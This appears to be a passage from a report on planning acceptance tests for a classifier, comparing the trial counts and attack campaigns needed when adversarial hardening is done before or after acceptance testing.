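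| What happens | Harden after acceptance | Harden before acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The first hardened version passes both tests | 5,990 trials, 2 attack campaigns | 2,995 trials, 1 attack campaign |
| The first hardened version fails the ordinary test, and the second passes both | 8,985 trials, 3 attack campaigns | 5,990 trials, 2 attack campaigns |
| The first hardened version passes both tests, but a new attack later forces another round of hardening | 8,985 trials, 3 attack campaigns | 5,990 trials, 2 attack campaigns |

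Hardening first always avoids one acceptance test and one attack campaign on a version that the programme was going to replace. That campaign's result was also fairly predictable, since all three ordinary classifiers in Bai and colleagues' experiments had a robust accuracy of 0%. A quick check by the developers would probably have revealed the weakness before formal testing began.

Early hardening also makes better use of a withheld sample. A sample of 4,603 presentations can test up to five candidates, but the programme must retire it once one of them passes. If the original version is tested first and passes, the sample is no longer available for testing hardened versions. Submitting only hardened versions lets the programme use the same sample through several failed attempts.

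Testing the original version first makes sense when the unit needs a classifier urgently and hardening would take much longer. If hardening took six months instead of three weeks, those 2,995 trials would let the unit use the original version for about five months while it waited, provided that attacks were unlikely during that time.

A programme in that position might also want to be able to add a detector and fallback later without collecting more ordinary presentations. To keep 95% confidence overall, the original version would have to pass all 7,376 trials, and the detector and fallback would have to add no errors when testers replayed those trials. The longer test would take 74 days, and an original version that failed on 0.02% of presentations would have only a 23% chance of passing it. Unless the programme already has a record that long, it would usually do better to test the complete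 system on 2,995 new presentations.
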